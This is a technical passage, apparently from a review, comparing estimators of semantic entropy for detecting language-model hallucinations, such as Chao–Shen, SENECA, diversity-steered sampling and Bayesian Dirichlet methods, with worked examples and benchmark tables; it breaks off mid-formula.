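The Miller–Madow correction adds $(K-1)/(2n)$ to the plug-in entropy estimate, where $n$ is the number of sampled answers and $K$ is the number of meanings the model could produce, which is unknown. For the earlier sample of ten answers, with classes of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, setting $K$ to the five observed meanings raises the estimate from 1.36 to 1.56 nats, but this still ignores any unseen meanings.

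The formula can be badly wrong even with the true $K$. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over a hundred others. The true entropy is 0.0125 nats, so the plug-in estimate can be too low by at most that much, but with ten sampled answers the formula gives a bias of −5 nats. The approximation works only if every meaning turns up many times in the sample. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) cites a proof that the worst-case error of both estimates does not approach zero if the sample grows only in proportion to $K$.

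*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the same correction to mutual information, which can't be negative, and got values as low as −3.2 bits when there were too few samples. A negative value shows that the estimate is wrong, but the paper warns that other corrections, including the type described next, "fail silently".

### Estimating the probability of unseen meanings

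Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch ten insects and want to know how much of the population belongs to species they haven't caught. The Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, uses the number of singletons, $f_1$, which here means the number of meanings that occur exactly once:

$$\text{unseen probability} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This works because each of the ten answers can be treated as a new draw after the other nine. Its meaning is new only if the answer is a singleton, so the share of answers with a new meaning is $f_1/n$. This share estimates the unseen probability after nine answers instead of ten, so it is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$.

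The sample of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 has three singletons among ten answers, so the estimated unseen probability is 0.3 and the coverage is the remaining 0.7. McCabe and colleagues also estimate how many meanings exist by dividing the number of observed meanings by the coverage, giving 5/0.7, or about 7.1. This assumes that the meanings covering 70% of the probability are also 70% of all meanings, but the missing 0.3 could be three meanings with a probability of 0.1 each or thirty with 0.01 each.

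The Chao–Shen estimator uses the coverage to correct the entropy. It first multiplies every observed share by the coverage, to leave room for the unseen meanings. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in the sample at all:

$$\hat H = -\sum_k \frac{q_k \ln q_k}{1-(1-q_k)^n}, \qquad q_k = \text{coverage} \times \frac{n_k}{n}$$

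For the example, the calculation is:

| Answers in the class | Observed share | Scaled share $q$ | $-q \ln q$ | Chance of appearing in ten answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.987 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.275 | 0.779 | 0.353 |
| 1 (three classes) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.186 | 0.516 | 0.361 each |

The contributions add up to 1.81 nats, compared with 1.36 before the correction. A meaning with a probability of 0.07 appears in only about half of samples of ten, so each one that does appear is counted about twice to make up for a similar meaning that the sample missed. This second step is the Horvitz–Thompson method, which statisticians use when some members of a population are more likely to enter a sample than others.

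The Chao–Shen correction can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a model answers Melbourne 99% of the time and Sydney 1% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.06 nats. About 9% of ten-answer samples contain exactly one Sydney. For such a sample, the plug-in estimate is already too high at 0.33 nats, and the correction raises it to 0.53.

### When the correction breaks down

If all ten answers have different meanings, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability covered by the sample is zero. Estimating the number of meanings then requires dividing by zero, and the Chao–Shen formula becomes 0/0. The software library that McCabe and Huang used avoids this by counting nine singletons (meanings sampled once) instead of ten, which gives an entropy of 4.82 nats.

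Good–Turing also fails when the sample has no singletons. If ten answers form five pairs with matching meanings, it estimates the probability of unseen meanings as zero, although a model with five equally likely meanings and a model with eight could both produce that sample.

The hybrid estimator of McCabe and colleagues handles these cases with a second way of counting meanings, U_EigV, which uses degrees of entailment instead of all-or-nothing classes. It builds a matrix of the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers and computes a count from its eigenvalues. For two answers whose average entailment probability in the two directions is $w$, the count is

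$$\frac{2}{1+w}$$

if each answer fully entails itself. Two paraphrases count as one meaning and two unrelated answers as two. "1998" and "1 October 1998", where only the second entails the first, count as 1.33. With more answers, the count equals the number of classes if entailment is complete within every class and absent between classes.

The hybrid takes the larger of U_EigV and the Good–Turing count, or U_EigV alone if all the answers differ. It then divides the number of observed meanings by the result and uses this ratio as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula. This always gives an entropy estimate, but the estimated number of meanings can fall even though the answers have become more varied. With eight singletons and one pair, the Good–Turing count is 45. If the pair splits too, all ten answers differ and the hybrid switches to U_EigV, which can't exceed ten, so the estimated number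 of meanings falls by at least 35.

SENECA replaces the Good–Turing estimate. A meaning with probability $p$ goes unseen in $n$ answers with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected unseen probability. McCabe and Huang start from a guess $m$ for the unseen probability, scale the observed shares by $1-m$, and divide $m$ evenly among an estimated $v$ unseen meanings. These probabilities imply an expected unseen probability of

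$$\mu(m) = \sum_k q_k(1-q_k)^n + m\left(1-\frac{m}{v}\right)^n, \qquad q_k = (1-m)\frac{n_k}{n}$$

The method finds the guess $m$ that equals the value it gives, $\mu(m) = m$, and puts it into the Chao–Shen formula. For the sample of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 with $v = 1.5$, a guess of 0.30 gives 0.17, and a guess of 0.10 gives 0.18. The guess and the result are equal only at about 0.18. McCabe and Huang prove that exactly one such value exists if $v$ is within certain limits.

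The table below compares the estimates for different samples of ten answers. To keep the calculation simple, $v$ comes from Chao1, an ecological formula based on how many meanings appear exactly once and how many exactly twice. McCabe and Huang normally use a more complex method but found that the choice of method made little difference.

| Class sizes | Unseen probability, Good–Turing | Unseen probability, SENECA | Plug-in entropy | Chao–Shen entropy | SENECA entropy |
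|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 2 and eight singletons | 0.80 | 0.63 | 2.16 | 3.81 | 3.47 |
| Ten singletons | 1 | 0.79 | 2.30 | undefined | 4.23 |

SENECA gives sensible probabilities for unseen meanings in both problem cases. In the middle rows, its entropy estimates are close to Chao–Shen's, because scaling the shares less also makes the second step smaller.

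The first row matters most for strong models, which often give the same answer every time. All three estimates are zero there, so they cannot distinguish a model that never varies from one that gives another answer 5% of the time. Bayesian estimators, covered in the next section, can avoid an estimate of exactly zero by adding an assumption about which distributions are likely.

### Accuracy against a hundred answers

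McCabe and colleagues tested the corrections on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Besides HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ, they used POTATO, a set of 131 questions they made with GPT-4-turbo. Each POTATO question has several correct answers. For example, a question that asks for a piece by Beethoven has hundreds.

Nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy, so the researchers used an estimate from 100 answers as the reference. They then measured the mean squared error of each ten-answer estimate. These four of the 20 combinations show the range:

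| Dataset and model | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Gemma 3 12B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| SQuAD, Mistral 7B | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| POTATO, Phi 3.5 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| BioASQ, Gemma 3 12B | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in every combination. On BioASQ with Gemma 3, its squared error was less than half that of the plug-in estimate, but its typical error (the square root) was still 0.83, compared with 1.34 for the plug-in.

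The reference has the same flaw as the estimates tested against it. It weights answers by their token probabilities, but it is still a plug-in estimate and gives unseen meanings a probability of zero. It can't exceed ln 100 (4.61 nats), and it will be too low for a model with many rare meanings. An estimate that was correctly higher than the reference would be counted as wrong. The improvement over the plug-in estimate is probably real, because the reference should be closer to the truth than a plug-in estimate from ten answers. But the exact errors and small differences between corrected estimates are less reliable.

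McCabe and colleagues defend the reference by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each further group of ten answers added little information. That doesn't rule out many rare meanings that each add little to any group of ten but together add a lot. Mistakes in grouping also affect the reference. If the grouping model splits paraphrases into separate classes, both the reference and the estimates will be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

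On a few questions, the hybrid overestimated the entropy by a factor of ten or more. For three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 nearly always gave the same answer, but an answer with a rare second meaning happened to be among the first ten.

### Simulations with known entropy

Simulations avoid the reference problem because the experimenter chooses the true distribution. McCabe and Huang used 72 distributions from eight families, each with nine sizes ranging from 2 to 50 meanings. They drew ten samples from each distribution, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared SENECA with seven other estimators. This table gives the average root-mean-square error for three of the families. In a Zipf distribution, the probability of the $r$-th most likely meaning is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, so the probabilities drop more steeply when $\alpha$ is higher.

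| Distribution | Number of meanings | Plug-in | James–Stein | Chao–Shen | Chao–Wang–Jost | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | up to 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | 20 to 50 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Zipf, exponent 1 | up to 10 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| | 20 to 50 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Zipf, exponent 1.5 | up to 10 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
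| | 20 to 50 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

James–Stein pulls the observed shares towards equality, and Chao–Wang–Jost also uses the number of meanings that occur exactly twice. SENECA had the lowest average error in all eight families when there were more than ten possible meanings, but James–Stein was often slightly better when there were ten or fewer. Chao–Shen had little bias with many meanings, but its estimates varied a lot from sample to sample, and SENECA balanced bias and variation better.

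SENECA divides the unseen probability evenly among the unseen meanings. This is wrong for the Zipf distributions, but SENECA still did well on them. It also did best overall on 58 real collections of tropical insects.

The simulated distributions are more spread out than many language models' answers. In the six families defined by fixed formulas, the most likely meaning never has a probability above 0.75, and Claude Opus 4.6's mean agreement on SimpleQA was higher than that. For a model whose answers to most questions have only one or two meanings, the rows with few meanings are more relevant, and in those rows all the corrections give similar results.

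### Why better estimates find few extra errors

McCabe and Huang then tested whether the corrected estimates detect wrong answers better. Five models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters answered up to 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, ten times per question. The combined AUROC values of SENECA, Chao–Shen, Chao–Wang–Jost, James–Stein and a fifth estimator, Bonachela, differed by at most about 0.00055. All five scored higher than both standard versions of semantic entropy. U_EigV, the count based on degrees of entailment, ranked first, followed by the hybrid entropy and then a version of SENECA that takes its number of meanings from U_EigV.

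These five estimators differed widely in the simulations. With 20 to 50 equally likely meanings, James–Stein's error was nearly three times SENECA's. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and with ten answers that order can't differ much between estimators. Each estimator uses only the sizes of the meaning classes, and ten answers can form only 42 combinations of sizes. All the estimators rank a unanimous sample as the least uncertain. They can differ only in how they order the other 41 combinations, and most of that order is obvious.

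The Chao–Shen estimate also depends mainly on the number of observed classes. With ten answers, every class with a scaled share between 0.05 and 0.5 contributes between 0.35 and 0.37 nats, so the corrected entropy is about 0.36 times the number of observed classes unless one class dominates or nearly all the answers differ. In the table above, the sample split 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 and the sample of five pairs both have five classes, so their corrected entropies are almost the same even though their plug-in entropies are quite different.

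The earlier comparison by McCabe and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Among eleven scores, the number of observed meanings, the Good–Turing count, the plug-in entropy and the Chao–Shen entropy all had the same range of possible ranks, 7 to 11. Allowing for unseen meanings with Good–Turing made no detectable difference. U_EigV ranked between first and third, but it doesn't estimate unseen meanings, since it can't exceed the number of answers and can be lower than the number of observed classes. Its advantage probably comes from the degrees of entailment, which contain information that the class sizes leave out. The hybrid estimates also use U_EigV, so some of their success may come from this information too.

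Someone who knew the exact entropy would still miss errors that a model repeats every time, and would wrongly flag questions with several right answers. McCabe and Huang say the gains are modest partly because ranking answers doesn't strictly test how well a method estimates entropy.

The order of the top methods is somewhat uncertain because the correctness labels came from Granite 4.0 H Small, one of the five models under test, although a differently worded judging prompt gave much the same results.

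### Searching for unseen meanings

The estimators above use the same ten answers. Another approach changes the sampling to make new meanings more likely to appear. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary sampling produces different meanings only by chance. Its method, SDLG, replaces a word that matters for the meaning of a finished answer and lets the model continue from there.

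Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, steer the model while it writes. Before each token, a small entailment model compares the unfinished answer, extended by each candidate token, with all earlier answers. The program then lowers the log-probability of tokens that lead towards a meaning it already has:

$$\ln \tilde q(\text{token}) = \ln p(\text{token}) - \lambda \max_{s} E(\text{answer so far}, s)$$

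Here $E$ is the entailment probability between the unfinished answer and an earlier answer $s$, averaged over both directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary entailment models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho retrained a small part of one on sentences cut off at random points.

Steering changes how often each answer appears in the sample, so each answer gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its probability under steering. Suppose a model would answer Melbourne 90% of the time and Sydney 10%, but steering makes the two equally likely. Each Melbourne answer gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each Sydney answer 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Five answers of each kind have total weights of 9 and 1, which restores the original shares of 90% and 10%.

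With 16 answers per question, the AUROC values of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B Instruct were:

| Dataset | Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | SDLG | Diversity-steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

These gains are much larger than the differences between the corrected estimators. A likely reason is that steering adds information. If ten ordinary answers are all "Melbourne", no formula can recover the model's second choice from them, but a steered sample may contain it, and the token probabilities show how likely that answer was.

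The evidence has some weaknesses. The standard deviations in the table's source range from 0.02 to 0.08 for this model, and the correctness labels come from ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3, which agreed poorly with people on full-sentence answers. Averaged across Park and Cho's models, the gain over ordinary sampling was 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on both CoQA and AmbigQA, although they write that the advantage is clearer on open-ended and ambiguous questions than on TriviaQA. They didn't check the entropy values against a larger sample, so the results show a better ranking but not necessarily a more accurate entropy.

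Steering can make a model produce nonsense. Park and Cho asked Llama 3 for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Eight ordinary answers covered two methods, both based on the brightness of stars. Eight steered answers added a third method, which uses the cosmic microwave background, but four of the eight were nonsensical, including "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". The weights should limit the influence of such unlikely answers, but they still took up half of the steered sample.

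The method is also slow. It must generate answers one after another, whereas ordinary sampling can run in parallel, and it needs many entailment checks for every token. It also requires the model's token probabilities.

Beam search is a simpler way to avoid repeats. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Throw Away Your Beams*, found that when answers were a few tokens long, 30% to 50% of ten ordinary samples repeated an earlier text. These repeats help show how common an answer is when only the text is available, but they add nothing when the token probabilities are available. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore take the ten different texts that beam search finds and weight each by its probability.

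They prove that this gives a smaller expected squared error than ten random samples, for a score that measures disagreement with the chosen answer, whenever the texts cover more than a certain share of the total probability:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{10}} = 0.842$$

On TriviaQA, this condition held for 23% of questions overall and for 41% of those with two-token answers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice beam search improved the ranking for all six models tested. In a test with Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, beam search performed well with only three to five candidates and levelled off quickly, while ordinary sampling improved more slowly and stayed behind. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where ordinary samples seldom repeat the same text. Beam search candidates always differ in text but can share a meaning, so "Michael Jackson" and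 "M. Jackson" can take up two of the ten places.

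## Bayesian estimates from one to ten answers

A Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy starts from a prior over the model's distribution of meanings and updates it with each sampled answer, so the estimate can stay above zero even when all the answers match. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, by researchers at Spotify, combines this approach with token probabilities. The method can score a question from a single answer, and a stopping rule sets how many answers to sample for each question.

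### From counts to an expected entropy

Suppose first that a model's answers to a question have a known number of possible meanings, $K$. The method represents uncertainty about their probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1. Before sampling, every meaning has the same parameter, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, all lists are equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ favours lists in which a few meanings have most of the probability. The Spotify researchers used $\alpha = 0.5$.

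Each sampled answer adds 1 to the parameter of its meaning. With $n_k$ answers in class $k$, the parameters become $a_k = \alpha + n_k$, with a total of $A$, and the average entropy under the updated belief is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k}{A}\,\psi(a_k+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth function close to the logarithm. For the Melbourne sample of 7, 2 and 1, this gives 0.80 nats if only three meanings are possible, the same as the plug-in estimate. If five are possible, it gives 1.01.

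### What a single answer contributes

Take two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$. After one answer the parameters are 2 and 1. For whole numbers, $\psi(m+1)$ is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ minus a constant that cancels here, so

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right) - \tfrac23\left(1+\tfrac12\right) - \tfrac13 = 0.5 \text{ nats.}$$

After one answer, the plug-in estimate of entropy is 0, while the expected entropy is still 0.5, whichever answer the model gave. Counts alone therefore give every question the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5. Any ranking of the questions has to come from the sequence probabilities.

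The method uses these as lower bounds. If the exact text "Melbourne" has a probability of 0.9, then all the wordings of Melbourne together have a probability of at least 0.9. With several answers, the bound for a class is the sum over its different texts, counting repeated texts once. The program discards every list of probabilities that breaks a bound and averages the entropy over the rest. In the two-meaning example, one answer now gives:

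| Sequence probability of the answer | Expected entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 |

Low bounds barely change the estimate, and a full sentence may have a sequence probability of only 0.001 even if the model is certain of its meaning. The method should therefore gain much less from one long answer than from one short one.

### The number of possible meanings

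In practice, the number of meanings $K$ is unknown. The researchers used 200 training questions from each dataset to estimate how often each value of $K$ occurs. For a new question, the method excludes values smaller than the number of meanings already seen, then averages the expected entropy over the remaining values, weighted by their estimated frequency.

The belief about how many meanings are possible has a large effect on the estimate. After five matching answers, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and without using sequence probabilities, the expected entropy is 0.23 nats if two meanings are possible and 1.35 nats if ten are. If two and ten meanings were equally common in training, the method would report the average, 0.79 nats.

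The published method only rules out numbers of meanings that the sample has made impossible. A full Bayesian update would also reweight the remaining numbers by how probable the sample is under each. Five matching answers have a probability of 49% with two possible meanings but only 2% with ten, so the update would lower the probability of ten meanings from 50% to 4%, and the expected entropy to 0.27.

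### AUROC by budget

The experiments tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Mistral Small 24B Instruct on TriviaQA, SQuAD, SVAMP and NQ. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each dataset, 100 times each, at temperature 1. The researchers kept 800 questions for testing and drew smaller samples from each question's 100 answers. As in the 2024 semantic entropy experiment, they tested how well the score predicted whether a separate answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, was right.

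In the first experiment, every question got the same number of answers. These are the mean AUROC values over the twelve combinations of model and dataset:

| Answers per question | Bayesian estimate | Standard semantic entropy, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.765 |
| 9 | 0.795 | 0.785 |

The advantage is large with one or two answers and small with five or more. For comparison, the log-likelihood of the graded answer had a mean AUROC of 0.64, but with Mistral it beat the one-answer Bayesian estimate on three of the four datasets.

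The correctness labels may have favoured the Bayesian method. They were based on word-overlap F1 with a threshold of 0.5, so answer length could affect both the labels and the estimated entropy. Long answers have low sequence probabilities, which loosen the bounds and raise the estimate. But the log-likelihood should benefit from the same bias, and it did worse than the Bayesian estimate for both Llama models, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

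The current preprint of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports that the method needs 59% of the usual number of answers to reach the same AUROC, an average saving of 41% across datasets. The abstract in the journal's record gives 53% instead of 59%. Neither version specifies whether its figure comes from the fixed or the adaptive experiment.

In the fixed-budget results, the number of answers saved by the Bayesian estimate varied by dataset and model. On NQ, five answers with the Bayesian estimate were enough to match ten with length-normalised semantic entropy for all three models. On SQuAD it took six, eight or nine, depending on the model. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the standard estimates performed slightly better than the Bayesian estimate from six answers on.

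The paper's stated aim is better entropy estimates, but it evaluates them only by AUROC. The 100 answers per question could have been used to compute a reference entropy, as McCabe and colleagues did.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The belief about the probabilities also gives a variance for the entropy, which shows how precise the estimate is. In the adaptive version, the program keeps sampling answers to a question until this variance falls below a threshold, $\gamma$. (The formula and the pseudo-code in the paper print the inequality the other way round, which would stop sampling while the estimate was still imprecise. The accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.)

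In the paper's main experiment, which it reports in plots, the adaptive estimate ranked answers better than the other entropy estimates at every average budget. It also beat the log-likelihood and p(True) at every budget for the two Llama models, and for Mistral at budgets of three or more answers.

The researchers expect harder questions to receive more answers, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, the belief develops like this:

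| Answers so far | Expected entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Two matching | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Two different | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Ten matching | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| One, with a sequence probability of 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If the program stops when the standard deviation of its entropy estimate falls below 0.15 ($\gamma$ = 0.0225), then from counts alone it would stop after two different answers but continue after ten matching ones. Entropy changes little around an even split, so a disagreement quickly narrows the estimate, whereas after matching answers the other meaning could still have a probability of 10% or 0.1%. Using the sequence probability can reverse this pattern by ending the sampling early on a question with a confident short answer. When the number of meanings is uncertain, a disagreement can also make the entropy less certain.

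### A prior for each question

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, use the same Dirichlet belief and the same lower bounds, but need no training questions. They estimate the number of meanings from the first answer to each question. Their prior is a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, and its parameter is a weighted perplexity:

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln p_j}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

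Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and the weight $w_j$ measures how much deleting that token changes the meaning of the answer. Suppose the answer is "It was Melbourne", with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the first two tokens have a probability of 0.9 each. Lowering the probability of "Melbourne" from 0.5 to 0.1 raises $\lambda$ from 1.8 to 6.7, which makes the expected number of meanings much higher.

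The method then updates this prior using how likely the answers are under each possible number of meanings, a step the Spotify method omits. As printed, however, the update uses the answers twice, because it averages their likelihood over a distribution that has already been updated on them.

Later answers come from guided exploration, which replaces an important token in an earlier answer, as SDLG does in the previous section. The replacement is one of the three most likely alternatives. To correct for the forced choice, the new answer is weighted by the probability of the replacement token. If that probability is 0.1, the answer adds 0.1 to its meaning class instead of 1, and the totals are then rescaled. Sampling stops once the variance is below the threshold.

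Sun and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on CoQA, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. With an average of two answers per question, their method had a mean AUROC of 0.80, which standard semantic entropy needed five answers to reach. The strongest competitor, semantic entropy with diverse answers from SDLG, averaged 0.71 with two answers. The paper describes this difference as a 12.6% improvement, which is relative. The absolute difference was 0.089 with two answers and 0.051 with five.

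The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Version | AUROC, two answers on average | AUROC, five answers on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| Number of meanings fixed at one more than observed | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Same number of answers for every question | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| No guided exploration | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| Same number of answers, no Bayesian estimate | 0.759 | 0.866 |

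Adaptive stopping helped most with two answers, and the prior on the number of meanings helped most with five. When the average budget was five, many CoQA questions received only one or two answers, while most SimpleQA questions received close to the maximum. This suggests that harder questions get more answers, at least between datasets.

These AUROC values are hard to compare with others because of how the questions were labeled. GPT-4.1 judged three answers per question, and a question counted as a hallucination if any of them contradicted the reference. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, this rule labels the question a hallucination 66% of the time. Questions with varied answers are therefore more likely to be labeled hallucinations, which helps any method that measures disagreement. For Llama 2 on SimpleQA, 98.5% of questions counted as hallucinations, so the AUROC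 there depends on the remaining 15 or so in every thousand. The comparison also omits *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, the most similar earlier method.

### Leaving the unseen probability undivided

Standard semantic entropy divides the probabilities of the observed classes by their total, which hides how much probability the sample has missed. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, keep this information without a Dirichlet prior. They add up the sequence probabilities of the different texts sampled and assign the remaining probability to the whole set of possible meanings, which includes one extra element for everything the sample has not covered. To compute an entropy, they split that remaining probability evenly among all the elements.

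In their example, the question is for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial". Five sampled texts give George VI (twice, with different capitals), "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. The method also allows for vague answers. "Queen elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another Elizabeth, so half of its probability goes to each. The table compares a case where the sampled texts cover 80% of the probability with one where each text is half as likely:

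| Meaning | Unseen probability 0.2 | Unseen probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.140 | 0.170 |
| Anyone else | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| **Evidential semantic entropy (nats)** | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| **Standard semantic entropy (nats)** | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The researchers tested the method with five short answers per question on ten Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models and four datasets, using 500 questions for each combination. GPT-4o mini marked a separate low-temperature answer. Two of the ten models show the typical differences in AUROC:

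| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Unseen probability alone | Evidential semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | NQ | 0.755 | 0.782 | 0.775 |
| | SQuAD | 0.776 | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| | SVAMP | 0.860 | 0.892 | 0.886 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | NQ | 0.727 | 0.673 | 0.740 |
| | SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.757 | 0.786 |
| | SVAMP | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
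| | TriviaQA | 0.786 | 0.725 | 0.804 |

The gains over semantic entropy are mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, about the size of the confidence intervals. The method beat each of seven competitors in significantly more than half of the 40 combinations. The significance test assumes the combinations are independent, but they share questions and closely related models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the advantage over kernel language entropy was not significant.

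The unseen probability includes all texts not in the sample, some of which may be new wordings of a meaning already sampled. For long answers, it is close to 1 even if all the sampled answers agree, so Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues limit their method to short answers. As the unseen probability nears 1, their result approaches the logarithm of the number of observed classes plus one, provided no class entails another. The Bayesian estimate works better for long answers because it still uses the counts and the prior when the bounds are weak.

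### What the methods need

The choice of prior can matter more than the data when there are few answers. With two possible meanings and no sequence probabilities, matching answers give these expected entropies:

| Prior parameter $\alpha$ | One answer | Ten matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The Spotify researchers tried all three values of $\alpha$ with Llama 2 on TriviaQA and found that the AUROC hardly changed. This is compatible with the table, because changing $\alpha$ can change every entropy but leave most of the ranking intact. With a fixed variance threshold, however, sampling can stop at a different point when $\alpha$ changes, so a user who changes the prior should choose the threshold again.

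The training questions for the Spotify method need no reference answers, because they only serve to show how many meanings occur. But they do need many sampled answers. With 100 answers to each of 200 questions, training takes 20,000 answers per model and dataset. If the method then saves 41% of ten answers per question, it takes about 5,000 questions to save as many answers as training used. A prior learned from one kind of question may also be wrong for another.

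All three methods use token probabilities. Without them, the Dirichlet estimate still works with two or more answers but can no longer rank questions from a single answer, and evidential semantic entropy cannot be computed.

### A precise entropy can belong to a wrong answer

Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" with a sequence probability of 0.99. In the two-meaning example, the expected entropy after one answer is 0.03 nats and the variance is tiny, so adaptive sampling stops immediately. The entropy estimate is accurate, but its variance only measures uncertainty about how much the model's answers vary. The program may therefore draw the fewest samples for the errors that the model repeats most consistently.

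The unseen probability sometimes gives only a weak warning of error. Falcon 40B Instruct named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character. Standard semantic entropy was 0, but the sampled texts covered only 80% of the probability, which gave an evidential entropy of 0.33 nats. When the model correctly answered a question about the term for an object's reflective ability (albedo), standard entropy was also 0 and evidential entropy was 0.20 nats. The wrong answer scored higher, as it should, but the two scores are close, and their order would have reversed if the model had been more confident in Dickens.

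None of the three papers measured calibration. The Dirichlet belief does offer a confidence score for the most frequent answer, its expected probability:

$$\frac{n_k + \alpha}{n + K\alpha}$$

When all five sampled answers match, the agreement score is 1, but the Bayesian estimate with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.92 if two meanings are possible and 0.55 if ten are. These lower estimates would reduce the overconfidence that comes from small unanimous samples, but not the model's own overconfidence.

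## Two answers plus the model's stated confidence in reasoning models

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives an answer, so sampling ten answers to every question often takes too much compute. The model can also be asked to state its confidence in each answer, as the probability that the answer is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, by researchers at the University of Tartu, tests how well agreement among answers and stated confidence estimate uncertainty, separately and together, when only a few answers are sampled.

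### Combining agreement and stated confidence

The experiment tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice tests. Three tasks were in mathematics, eight in STEM (here meaning science, engineering and economics) and six in a group called humanities, which includes law and business. The researchers prompted the models to solve each problem and finish with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. They collected ten answers per question and simulated smaller samples by repeatedly drawing a few of the ten.

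The combined score is a weighted average:

$$\text{combined score} = \lambda\,\hat c + (1-\lambda)\,\bar v$$

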